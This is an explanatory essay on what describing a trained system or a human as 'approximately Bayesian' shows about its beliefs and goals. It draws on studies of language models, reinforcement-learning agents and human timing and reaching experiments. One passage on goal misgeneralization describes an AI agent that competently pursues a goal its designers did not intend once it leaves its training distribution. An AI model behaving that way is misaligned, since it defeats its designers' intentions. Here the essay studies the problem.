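# When describing a trained system as approximately Bayesian tells us anything about its goals

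## What "approximately Bayesian" can mean, and what counts as a goal

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Combined with a rule for choosing actions, it becomes Bayesian decision theory, a standard account of how to reason and act under uncertainty. Over the past few decades, cognitive scientists have also used the same mathematics to describe how people actually perceive, move and judge. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers in both fields often conclude that a system is "approximately Bayesian".

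Calling a trained system "approximately Bayesian" can mean several things, some of them much weaker than the phrase suggests. A small example is enough to show that the description may not indicate what the system is trying to achieve, although people tend to assume it does.

### One coin, two gamblers

Take a coin of unknown bias and write θ for its chance of landing heads. Someone who finds every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible has a uniform *prior*, the prior being the probabilities of the hypotheses before the data. The coin then shows 5 heads in 32 tosses. For any given θ, the probability of that exact sequence is θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷, and this is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data:

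P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a constant then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷. This is the Beta(6, 28) distribution, whose parameters are each one more than the corresponding exponent. The uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1), so updating on coin flips means adding the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second.

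A Bayesian forecasts the next toss by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*, which here gives heads a probability of (1 + heads)/(2 + tosses) = 6/34, or about 0.18. The raw frequency is 5/32, or about 0.16, so the prior still pulls the forecast slightly towards one half.

Bayes' theorem only relates probabilities held at a single moment. A further norm, conditionalization, requires an agent to adopt the posterior as its new belief once the data are in. The philosopher Michael Rescorla points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024) that an agent could obey the theorem at every instant and still violate this norm. So evidence that a system's probabilities are coherent at one time is not enough to show that it updates properly.

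Choosing an action also requires a *loss function* (or cost or, with the sign reversed, utility), which specifies how bad each outcome is. The Bayesian choice is the action with the smallest expected loss, the average of the losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ada must call the next toss and loses a dollar if she is wrong. Calling heads has an expected loss of 28/34 of a dollar, about 82 cents, and calling tails about 18 cents, so she calls tails. Ben has watched the same tosses and has the same prior and posterior, but he loses a dollar if he is *right*, so he calls heads.

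Ada and Ben hold identical beliefs but place opposite bets. Even an exact description of their shared posterior doesn't determine how each will bet, because it leaves out what each of them wants. Choosing a best guess at θ also requires a loss function. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the posterior's mean, 6/34; if only an exact hit counts, it is the posterior's peak, 5/32. Someone who hears only Ben's call cannot tell whether he expects tails and wants to be wrong or expects heads and wants to be right. Experimenters have tried to resolve this ambiguity in studies of human timing and reaching.

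### Three readings of "Bayesian"

On the *normative* reading, "Bayesian" describes the ideal solution to a task, and the system is measured against that solution. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used the coin formula in this way. It showed seven language models 100 tosses each of coins with biases 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and after every toss compared the model's forecast with (1 + heads)/(2 + tosses). Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts were often closer to 0 or 1 than the formula's value. These errors do not count against the normative reading, which requires only that the task's prior, likelihood and loss be stated correctly. For the same reason, the normative reading does not predict how any particular system will behave.

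On the *behavioural* reading, "approximately Bayesian" means that the system's outputs match those of some Bayesian model, whatever happens inside it. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) claim no more than this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They ask whether the models' forecasts behave in a Bayesian way and expressly decline to call the models themselves Bayesian.

A Bayesian description can be very easy to fit to behaviour. Rescorla borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a lectern, which can be described as staying put because it assigns high utility to occupying the best spot in the universe and is confident that it already does. The description fits perfectly but adds nothing to the law of inertia. In an experiment by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, pea plants with roots split between two pots grew more root in the pot with steady nutrients when the average supply was rich,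 and more in the variable pot when it was poor. Expected utility theory recommends this, given a suitably shaped utility function, but nobody takes it as evidence that plants compute expected utilities. The behavioural reading therefore needs a specified Bayesian model that predicts outputs across many conditions, preferably ones not used to fit it, and does so better than its non-Bayesian rivals.

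The *mechanistic* reading goes inside. It holds that internal states encode a posterior, change with evidence as a posterior should, and cause the outputs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, show how much evidence this takes. Their models recommended flights to a simulated user whose preferences (over price, duration, stops and departure time) they had to work out from earlier choices. One copy of a model had received extra training on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, another on the user's true choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues then asked four things of each copy:

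- Does it *act* Bayesian? The Bayes-trained copy agreed with the exact assistant 84% of the time and the other copy 69%, against 33% by chance.
- Does it *represent* the right beliefs? Linear probes, simple readers fitted to a network's internal activations, recovered beliefs about the user from both copies, more accurately from the Bayes-trained one.
- Does it *use* them? The researchers overwrote activations with a pattern standing for a chosen preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. On a measure where chance is about 0.5, the Bayes-trained copy scored 0.77 and the other copy 0.52.
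- Does it *compute* its choice from them by expected utility? Feeding the decoded beliefs into the exact formula barely improved on the Bayes-trained copy's own choices (0.86 against 0.84). For the other copy it helped more (0.78 against 0.69), a sign that it encoded information it was failing to use.

An investigator who used only the probes would have credited the copy trained on true choices with Bayesian beliefs, and might well have assumed that it acted on them. Even in the Bayes-trained copy, beliefs stayed readable in upper layers where overwriting them no longer changed the recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues give that copy only a partial pass on the last two tests, which seems right.

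### Marr's levels, and whether behaviour can reveal mechanism

Much of the confusion between these readings is about levels of analysis, a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. The *computational* level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the *implementation* level covers how neurons or chips realise them. The normative reading belongs to the computational level. The mechanistic reading is an algorithmic claim, though testing it requires knowing enough about the implementation to find the states and interfere with them. The behavioural reading doesn't quite have its own level, since it describes a mapping from inputs to outputs that many different algorithms could produce.

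In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of Bayes' rule. It can state the best answer to a problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps someone follows. They warn against inferring the steps from behaviour that fits the rule, because a neural network with quite different internals could approximate the same answer very closely.

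This does not make the behavioural reading a mere convenient fiction. Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that a "black-box" model, one that leaves out the inner workings, can still be a real explanation. For example, biologists explain the life cycles of cicadas by showing that prime-numbered periods are optimal for avoiding other species, without naming any mechanism inside the cicada.

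Rescorla argues that behaviour can support the mechanistic reading. He points out that people's responses shift quickly when the statistics of their surroundings change. In one study, people walked a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their answers drifted towards the session's average distance, even though they received no feedback after some practice trials. A prior that tracks recent distances explains the drift, and Rescorla sees no comparable explanation from those who say the mind only behaves *as if* it had priors. The philosopher Ned Block replies that whatever mimics a prior might also mimic a change of prior. Block is logically correct, but he offers no rival model to test, so Rescorla's position is stronger for now, at least for brains. The dispute matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can examine their internal workings directly.

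Better experiments also help distinguish models that apply Bayes' rule from models that don't. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev propose crossing four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of visual contrast in one simple task. The two kinds of model should make different predictions across the resulting 64 conditions. For one well-studied judgement, people's confidence in what they have just seen, they report that comparisons so far favour models that don't apply the rule.

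### What "approximately" leaves open

Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so a real system could at best come close, and the qualifier "approximately" is reasonable. How close a system comes depends on the measure. Suppose the correct forecast for heads is 6/34, and one forecaster answers 0 while another answers 12/34. Both miss by about 0.18, so they tie on total variation distance, which *BayesBench* uses to compare whole distributions. Tsvilodub and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. On that measure, the second forecaster's error is about 0.08 and the first's is infinite. A measure based on actions is even more lenient than total variation distance, because anyone in Ada's position whose forecast for heads is below one half will call tails, as a perfect Bayesian would.

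A model can also match the Bayesian forecast without matching the Bayesian posterior. For example, Beta(6, 28) and Beta(60, 280) both give a 0.18 probability of heads on the next toss, but after ten more heads in a row, the forecasts become 0.36 and 0.20. For this reason, Samanta and colleagues say that a model's next-toss forecast does not reveal its full posterior.

A model may also approximate Bayesian updating on some inputs and not others. Gupta and colleagues found that a sentence stating the coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction training, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever the sentence said, but the same kind of model adjusted well to a list of example tosses. Samanta and colleagues got visibly different forecasts from small models depending on whether the tosses arrived one message at a time or all in one prompt, which would make no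 difference to an ideal Bayesian.

The prior is the least constrained part of the description. An agent who starts with a Beta(50, 50) prior, nearly sure that the coin is fair, should forecast heads at 55/132, about 0.42, after the same 32 tosses. The agent has updated correctly, but the forecast is poor if the coin is lopsided. So "Bayesian" does not imply "accurate", and an observer who may choose the prior afterwards can reconcile many poor forecasts with Bayes' rule. For example, the larger models in *BayesBench* overshot towards the extremes, but Bayes' rule would prescribe overshooting if their prior were that every coin has a bias of either 0.1 or 0.9.

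Gupta and colleagues ran into a related problem when they switched a coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through 100 tosses. Ordinary updating did not fit the models' forecasts, but a modified rule did, in some cases almost perfectly. The rule multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a discount slightly below one before adding each new toss. With a discount of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than about ten tosses' worth of evidence, so the forecasts never settle. This is a defect if the coin's bias is fixed, but sensible if the bias drifts. Whether these models count as approximately Bayesian therefore depends on which kind of coin we assume they are tracking, and the data don't determine which. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) draws a harsher conclusion about people, that models relying on approximation cannot show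 that anyone is rational by Bayes' standard.

It also matters whether "approximately Bayesian" describes a trained network's forecasts or its training. A network may forecast like a Bayesian even if its training was not Bayesian updating over its weights, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explicitly rejects inferring Bayesian training from Bayesian forecasts.

### Three senses of "goal"

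"Goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean the *training objective*, which is the loss or reward that training optimises, such as accuracy in predicting the next word. The training objective belongs to the procedure that produced the system, and the system itself need not contain any trace of it.

An *attributed goal* is the utility function in a model that fits the system's behaviour. People attribute goals informally when they say a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for caution: a system may fail at something because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with other goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals. In their experiments, a language model steered through a grid towards a target square,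 and one layout included a key that opened nothing. The model picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Either a utility function that gives the key some value or a mistaken belief about what the key was for could explain this behaviour.

A *represented goal* is an internal state that determines which outcomes the system selects, so that changing the state alone changes the selection. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports something of this kind in a 64-layer coding model. The combined output of 122 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) encoded the next step of a programming task before the model began writing it. When the researchers transplanted this encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++, with success rates of up to 96%. This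 is strong causal evidence that the encoding controls which step the model writes. But the step came from the user's prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps re-reading it from there as it writes. The encoding is thus a represented *sub-goal* supplied by the instructions, and the result is not evidence that the model has a standing preference of its own.

The result of probing for goals depends on how one interprets an internal state, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out. Intervention reduces this problem because it tests what the state does. Psychologists have a behavioural counterpart called reward devaluation, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes with a rat in a maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot after the water is moved, it was pursuing water; if it keeps going there, it was following a habit.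 We could test Ben the same way by telling him that from now on he loses when his call is wrong. If he has been weighing a forecast against a payoff, he will switch to tails at once, without seeing another toss. If he only learned to call the rarer side, he will keep calling heads.

The flight model's posterior was about what the *user* wanted, and it is easy to confuse evidence about that posterior with evidence about the model's own goals. Someone could know every detail of the posterior and still know nothing about what the model itself would pursue, except that its training rewarded recommendations like the Bayesian assistant's.

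### Inside and outside the training distribution

Most tests of a trained system use new examples from its *training distribution*, the range of tasks or data it learned from and their frequencies. A network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases and sequences of up to 32 tosses might match Bayesian forecasts such as 6/34 to three decimals on new sequences. Good scores on these tests are expected because this kind of training favours Bayesian forecasts. They are much weaker evidence of how the network would perform on 10,000 tosses, or on coins from a mint that makes only heavily biased ones.

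For failures outside the training distribution, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which the system becomes incompetent, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues something its designers did not intend. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a game-playing agent that had learned to collect coins. In altered levels it still got through skilfully but no longer went for the coin. Its training had been compatible with more than one goal, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) bases its definition on this: in the new setting, the system could still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different one.

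More accurate beliefs about the world don't correct a mistaken goal. If an agent plans with a systematically biased picture of what is rewarding, improving its model of how the world works can make its behavior worse, because it pursues the wrong thing more efficiently. A sharper posterior would make Ben call the toss wrong more reliably. So when someone reports that a brain, a network or a language model is approximately Bayesian, we should ask which of the three readings the evidence supports, and what that reading predicts about what the system will aim at, or how it will behave, in situations nobody has tested.

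## Human timing and reaching: separating beliefs from costs

Whenever psychologists fit a Bayesian model to a person, they face the same problem as with Ben: it is hard to separate what the person expects from what the person wants. Timing and reaching tasks are useful for studying this problem because the experimenter sets the odds and the payoffs and can change either one.

In a standard timing task, a person sees two flashes, then tries to wait the same interval after the second flash before pressing a key. Some sessions use short intervals, from 494 to 847 milliseconds, and others use long ones, from 847 to 1,200. People's answers drift towards the middle of whichever range they are practising on, so they tend to make the 847-millisecond interval too short when it is the longest in the session and too long when it is the shortest. A prior explains this drift, as it did the walkers' in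 the previous section. Because the sense of time is noisy, someone who feels that an interval lasted 830 milliseconds, in a session whose intervals centre on about 670, should answer with something in between.

Jazayeri and Shadlen (2010) gave this explanation in *Temporal context calibrates interval timing*, but they also pointed out that a curve converting each noisy measurement directly into the best response would be a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. Such a curve is a *policy*, a rule that goes from what someone senses to what they do. Practice could shape it without the person having a separate prior or cost function. So the drift supports the behavioural reading of "Bayesian", but the mechanistic reading also needs evidence that the prior and the cost are separate parts that a person can recombine.

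### Why a good fit doesn't recover the parts

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, state the difficulty exactly. Let s be the true interval, x the person's noisy measurement of it, and ŝ a possible response. A Bayesian observer picks the ŝ that minimises

∫ P(x | s) × P(s) × L(s, ŝ) ds

where P(x | s) is the likelihood, P(s) is the prior, and L(s, ŝ) is the loss from responding ŝ when the truth is s. These three only ever appear multiplied together. So take any functions φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and φ₃(s) whose product is the same positive constant for every s, and multiply the prior by φ₁, the likelihood by φ₂ and the loss by φ₃. The whole integral grows or shrinks by that constant, the same ŝ still minimises it, and the person's responses don't change at all. A whole family of observers, with different beliefs and different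 costs, would behave identically. This is a failure of *identifiability*: the data could not single out one prior and one loss, however much of it the experimenter collected.

Two goalkeepers make this concrete. Cleo believes that a certain striker shoots left four times out of five, and her coach fines her $1 for every goal she lets in. Dan believes that the same striker shoots left half the time, but his coach fines him $4 for a goal on the left and $1 for a goal on the right. Each gets a glimpse of the run-up before diving, and a dive to the correct side always saves the shot. A Bayesian keeper dives left when

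P(left) × P(glimpse | left) × fine(left) > P(right) × P(glimpse | right) × fine(right)

Cleo has a prior that favours left by 4:1 and equal fines. Dan has an even prior and fines that favour left by 4:1. Both therefore dive left unless the glimpse favours right by more than 4:1, so a scout could not tell them apart even after watching them for years.

Now both coaches switch to a fine of $1 for a goal on the left and $4 for one on the right. Cleo's prior and the new fines cancel out, so she dives whichever way the glimpse favours. Dan's prior is even, so the fines lead him to dive right unless the glimpse favours left by more than 4 to 1. If the glimpse favours left by 2 to 1, Cleo dives left and Dan dives right.

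This works only if the new fines replace the old costs. Suppose Dan had never paid fines and hated conceding on the left four times as much as conceding on the right. If the new fines multiply that private dislike, his costs become equal, at 4 × 1 on the left and 1 × 4 on the right. With his even prior, he now does exactly what Cleo does, so the scout still can't tell them apart. An experimenter who changes the payoffs has to assume, or somehow check, that people have adopted the new ones in place of their own.

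Acerbi and colleagues list this assumption among the usual ways of resolving the degeneracy, along with restricting the likelihood with a theory of sensory noise and taking extra measurements in separate experiments or conditions. They tested such constraints on simulated observers whose priors, noise and losses they had set. One observer timed intervals, with sensory noise of about 10% of the interval and motor noise of about 7%. With the baseline design, the fits traded sensory noise against motor noise and misestimated both. In a second case, speed perception, the reconstructed components were fairly robust. The degeneracy is always present mathematically, but how much it distorts the estimates depends on the experiment, and researchers can check this by simulation before testing anyone.

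The assumption that people adopt the experimenter's costs now looks less plausible. Modellers very often assume that the cost grows with the square of the error. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, instead inferred the costs from people's behaviour and found that quadratic costs were not the best fit to any of their datasets. Effort seems to matter too. Someone who keeps reaching slightly short of a target might expect targets to be near, or might just be saving effort, and a modeller who leaves effort out will attribute the shortfall to the prior. That error is hard to spot because beliefs and costs are multiplied together, which is also what hides Dan's dislike of the left.

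### Changing one part at a time

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak condition for a Bayesian process. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. Their alternative is a learner that stores a separate response rule for each situation it has practised, much like a look-up table, and improves each rule by reinforcement.

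A third goalkeeper, Eve, has no opinion about the striker and has never thought about the fines. Being fined has gradually trained her to dive left unless the glimpse strongly suggests right. Her record matches Cleo's and Dan's. When the coaches change the fines, Cleo and Dan can change their dives on the next shot, but Eve keeps her old habit until the new fines have retrained her.

In Maloney and Mamassian's *transfer test*, a person learns a prior and a cost. The experimenter then changes only one of them and observes what the person does before feedback can teach a new rule. Someone who represents the prior and the cost separately should adjust at once, by the amount the theory predicts, while someone with a stored policy should lag.

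Some reaching experiments pass this test fairly well. In experiments that Julia Trommershäuser, Maloney and Michael Landy published in 2003, people pointed rapidly at a small target that overlapped a penalty zone. When the penalty went up, people aimed further from the zone, by roughly the right amount given the scatter of their own movements, and with little sign of gradual learning. They seem to have combined an existing belief about their own inaccuracy with a new cost. It helps that people have had a lifetime to learn how accurately they point.

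In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) varied the distribution of time intervals, from flat to lopsided or two-peaked, and the rule that converted timing errors into feedback. People's responses shifted with both, much as a Bayesian model predicted. The priors that best explained the responses were smoothed versions of the true distributions, and people had particular trouble learning that a distribution had two peaks. These results are good evidence that people learn the statistics and the scoring rule. But people received feedback as they practised, so Eve could also have produced a fair amount of this behaviour, given enough trials to build a new habit for each combination of distribution and rule.

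### Same policy, different parts

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the degeneracy as a test. In colour science, metamers are lights with different physical compositions that look identical. Similarly, two pairs of prior and cost function are prior–cost metamers if they have the same best policy. Cleo's beliefs and fines are a metamer of Dan's. Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one pair to its metamer and checked whether their behaviour changed.

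Here is how this could work with some made-up numbers. Suppose a timer's sensory noise is as large as the spread of the intervals, so that the posterior mean lies halfway between the measurement x and the average interval. At first the average interval is 800 milliseconds and the cost is the squared error. The best response is

x/2 + 400

The experimenter then lowers the average interval to 760 milliseconds and, at the same time, changes the scoring so that responses 20 milliseconds longer than the true interval score highest. The first change lowers the best response by 20 milliseconds and the second raises it by 20, so the best response is still x/2 + 400.

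Eve has only a policy, and her old rule still earns the best average score available, so feedback gives her no reason to change it. Someone with separate components has to learn both the new scoring and the shorter intervals, probably at different speeds. If they learn the scoring first, they will respond with x/2 + 420 for a while, and if they notice the shorter intervals first, with x/2 + 380. Either way, they leave the best policy and later return to it. This reverses the usual logic of a transfer test, because the Bayesian learner is the one whose performance temporarily gets worse.

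Sohn and Jazayeri ran the test on two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained in Bayesian terms, interval timing and visuomotor rotation. In visuomotor rotation, a person reaches for a target while an on-screen cursor moves at an angle to the hand's path, so they must aim to one side to compensate. The results supported the Bayesian learning strategy for timing but not for visuomotor rotation.

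The timing result is more persuasive than the rotation result. A purely rote learner has no reason to respond to a switch that leaves its best policy unchanged. A model with separate components also predicts which way people's responses will drift, whereas if people had simply noticed a change and started experimenting, their responses should scatter in all directions. The rotation result is harder to interpret because a learner with separate components could also show no change after the switch, if it updated both components at matching rates. In the example above, someone halfway through updating each, expecting an average of 780 and aiming 10 milliseconds long, still responds with x/2 + 400. So the rotation result doesn't rule out separate components, though a stored policy is the simpler explanation.

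The two tasks also differ in what the fitted cost function can predict. In timing, an experimenter who has worked out a person's prior can predict how they will respond to a new scoring rule, because the cost affects behaviour separately from the prior. The cost function comes close to a represented goal, though a small one set by the experimenter. In reaching, if people do handle rotations with a stored policy, the cost function is only an attributed goal. It summarises what past feedback rewarded, so if the reward changes, it will be wrong until people have adapted through practice.

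There is also some neural evidence on timing. *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics* (Sohn, Narain and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys as they reproduced intervals. As an interval passes, the combined activity of many neurons traces out a path, and the point reached when the interval ends represents the elapsed time. The animals' expectations warped this path. Curving the path can bring its two ends closer together, as read out by later activity, which pulls estimates of the shortest and longest intervals towards the middle, as the Bayesian account requires. The same warping had the same effect in artificial recurrent networks.

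The recordings support the mechanistic reading of the prior's role, but they don't separate the prior from the cost. A warped path is a physical version of Jazayeri and Shadlen's direct curve, and a curve can have a scoring rule built into it as easily as a prior. Both the metamer experiment and the recordings are therefore needed. The behaviour in the experiment indicates that people can tell the prior and the cost apart, and the recordings indicate how expectations could change a response without a separate multiplication step.

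### When a prior only half carries over

A learner with separate components should also be able to combine an old prior with a new level of sensory noise. The evidence that people can do this is mixed. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) reviews an earlier experiment in which they succeeded. People first learned to find a target whose position came from either a narrow or a wide distribution, using a cue that could be precise or vague. The experimenters then switched the distribution and showed the new one with only one of the two cues for 200 trials. When the other cue came back, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight from before. They had never practised that combination, so they can't have been recalling a memorised response.

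Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Their 26 volunteers searched for a hidden octopus by moving a net along the screen. A white octopus and a black one tended to appear around different spots, and the position of one varied more than that of the other (a standard deviation of 2.5% of the screen's width, against 1%). Eight dots, representing the octopus's tentacles, roughly indicated its position. The dots had either a tight or a medium spread for the first 900 trials, before a third, wider spread appeared.

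The ideal response is easy to work out. When the prior and the cue are both bell-shaped, the best estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the cue is

prior variance / (prior variance + cue variance)

With eight dots, the variance of their centre is one eighth of the variance of a single dot. For the octopus that stays close to home, the weight on the dots should fall from 0.47 at the medium spread (3% of the screen) to 0.18 at the wide one (6%). For the octopus that strays, it should fall from 0.85 to 0.58. A person with separate components could make these large changes on first seeing the wider dots.

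The volunteers did not give the widely scattered dots significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told people that the two octopuses differed in how far they strayed. This time people relied less on the wide dots, though still far more than they should have. In a third experiment, people saw all three spreads from the start, so they had nothing to transfer, but they still relied too much on the dots. Difficulty with transfer therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

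The effect of the instruction is hard to explain with a pure look-up table, which cannot use a sentence about octopuses. Perhaps people can keep a prior separate when prompted, and otherwise use a rule that works well enough.

People could also fail in this way because they misjudge how unreliable the new dots are, which would lead them to give the dots the wrong weight even if they combined everything in a perfectly Bayesian way. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, designed a measure that allows for this. They estimated each person's prior and likelihood, used these to predict how much that person's weight on the cue should change in a new combination, and divided the actual change by the predicted one. A full Bayesian scores 1, and someone who doesn't transfer at all scores 0. If someone's weight is predicted to rise from 0.4 to 0.8 but rises only to 0.6, the score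 is 0.5.

The volunteers netted a coin in a pond, guided by five splashes and by what they had learned about each thrower's accuracy. One group learned about the two throwers one after the other and averaged 0.59 on new combinations. The other group learned about both at once and averaged 0.46, which was not reliably different. Both averages were clearly above 0 and below 1. Without the correction, the results would have looked like another failure to transfer, because the raw weights on the new trials showed no reliable effect of how scattered the splashes were.

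In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues introduced a spread of splashes that nobody had seen in training. People did better when it lay between two familiar spreads than when it lay beyond them, but fell short of the Bayesian prediction in both cases. A smooth stored policy would produce this pattern, because it is in effect a curve drawn through the situations people have practised, and it would work reasonably well between those situations and worse outside them. If people held a prior separately from the policy, it should not matter where the new spread lay, provided that they could judge it. Lin and colleagues got the same results in a second set of participants, so the results are unlikely to be noise.

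Their review of earlier work suggests that transfer is immediate when people have built up the relevant knowledge over a lifetime, as with locating things by sight and sound, or when the experimenter displays the prior on the screen. People do worse with priors learned in the past hour from trial-by-trial feedback. That would explain the reaching results, where the belief that transferred so well was about the person's own hand. It fits the timing results less well, because people there seem to have kept a recently learned prior separate from a recently learned cost.

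Even in timing, not every component carries over. Pourmohammadi and Sanayei (2023), in *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing*, gave 41 people sensory and motor timing tasks, with responses made by hand or eye movement. A Bayesian model fitted to one kind of response couldn't describe the biases in the other, and a model fitted to one task failed on the other. They attribute this to the stage at which people measure the interval, not to the prior. The result still fits poorly with the strong version of the Bayesian account, in which, as Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar describe it, the brain represents priors, likelihoods and losses independently and shares them across tasks. But a person might keep priors separate from losses and still measure intervals differently for hand and eye movements.

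Confidence is another place to look for a separate posterior, because people who have one could use it to judge how sure they should be. A 2026 conference poster, *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, adds to the evidence that Xue and Rahnev report against Bayesian accounts of confidence. If someone's choices reflect the prior but their confidence in those choices doesn't, the choices and the confidence can't both come from a single posterior.

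### What should a realist believe?

Philosophers were arguing about how literally to take Bayesian models of the brain before most of these experiments existed. In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès defended *instrumentalism*, the view that the models are useful tools for describing and predicting behaviour, but that their success doesn't justify saying the brain carries out Bayesian inference. Much of the evidence they considered concerned how people combine cues, and they wanted evidence about mechanism before drawing conclusions about it. This was a sensible position, since Maloney and Mamassian had shown that a quite different process can combine cues almost optimally.

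Instrumentalism still looks right for visuomotor rotation and the first octopus experiment, but it has become harder to defend for timing. An instrumentalist can keep using the Bayesian model to predict what happens when an experimenter swaps one prior–cost pair for its metamer. However, that prediction depends on the prior and the cost changing separately, and a theory on which people have only a policy predicts no change. Someone who accepts the successful prediction but denies that people have separate components ought to explain what else produces the result.

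Michael Rescorla's *realism* holds that when a Bayesian model explains behaviour well, this is a reason to believe that the mind really has states like the ones in the model. The metamer experiment supports realism against Ned Block's reply about mimicry, because a mimic would now have to imitate both a prior and a cost, and also reproduce the transition when these change but the best policy does not. Such a mimic remains logically possible, but describing it is starting to look like a longer way of describing a system with a prior and a cost.

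Still, each experiment supports realism only for the task it tested. The timing results don't show that people learn a rotation, or catch an octopus, in the same way that they time intervals. And a transfer score of 0.59 doesn't fit well with either a complete set of separate components or a look-up table alone. People might mix the two strategies, or some people might use one and some the other, and an average can't distinguish these possibilities. This is compatible with realism, but realists shouldn't talk about "the Bayesian brain" as though one answer covered every task and person.

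Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel take a more practical view in *Bayesian Reverse-Engineering Considered as a Research Strategy for Cognitive Science* (2016). They treat a Bayesian model as a starting point that specifies the problem and the best solution. Researchers then use rules of thumb to form hypotheses about the algorithm and the neurons. The research on timing fits this description well. Researchers used the Bayesian model to identify a bias towards the middle of the range, Jazayeri and Shadlen showed that a direct curve could produce it, and Sohn and colleagues later found something like that curve in the frontal cortex.

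The strategy has a risk, though, because a model can lead people to look for things that aren't there. Someone who assumed that each part of the Bayesian account of visuomotor rotation matched a part of the motor system might spend years searching for a separate cost function. Zednik and Jäkel's advice works best with a transfer test early on, before any neural experiments.

Xue and Rahnev would draw the line differently. Their "explicit-Bayes hypothesis" counts an algorithm as Bayesian only if it applies Bayes' rule. This excludes some models that use sampling or a learned shortcut from data to posterior, even if their designers built them to approximate Bayesian inference. It would presumably exclude the timing curve too. The criterion is clear, but whether a brain applies Bayes' rule is a different question from whether it keeps its expectations and costs apart. A brain might keep them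 apart, as the metamer result suggests, and still combine them without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Whether it keeps them apart matters more for predicting what a person will do under a new scoring rule.

Williams and Drayson insist on separating the question of whether a model describes a system's inner workings or treats it as a black box from the question of whether we should take its claims as true or only as useful. The metamer experiment shows why this distinction helps. It used only behaviour, but it bears on a matter of fact, whether people track the prior and the cost separately. Conversely, a scientist could write down a detailed model of neurons passing probabilities to each other and regard it as a convenient fiction. Colombo and Seriès were right that the behavioural evidence of their day left the mechanism open, but it doesn't follow that a model without a mechanism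 can only be a tool.

### Does any of this make people rational?

Arnon Levy's argument concerns the normative reading. He says that even if the realist is right and a Bayesian model describes the mind accurately, it doesn't follow that people meet the standard of rational belief, which is Bayes' rule. Realistic models have people approximate Bayesian inference, for example by considering a few samples from the posterior, and a mind that approximates Bayes' rule doesn't obey it. So the more realistic the model is, the less it can show that anyone meets that standard.

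One of the two replies Levy considers is that people are at least *approximately* rational. But someone who is only approximately rational can still be certain to lose money. Suppose Ada will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Her prices are close to a coherent pair, such as 50 and 50, but anyone who sells her both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out a dollar whatever the weather, so she loses 10 cents.

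Being close to the Bayesian standard seems to have some value, since her loss is only ten cents and would be one cent if her prices were 51 and 50. But closeness depends on the measure, as it did for the coin forecasts, and the standard doesn't determine which measure to use or how close is close enough. Lin and colleagues' score of 0.59 measures how far people adjust their weights, not how rational they are.

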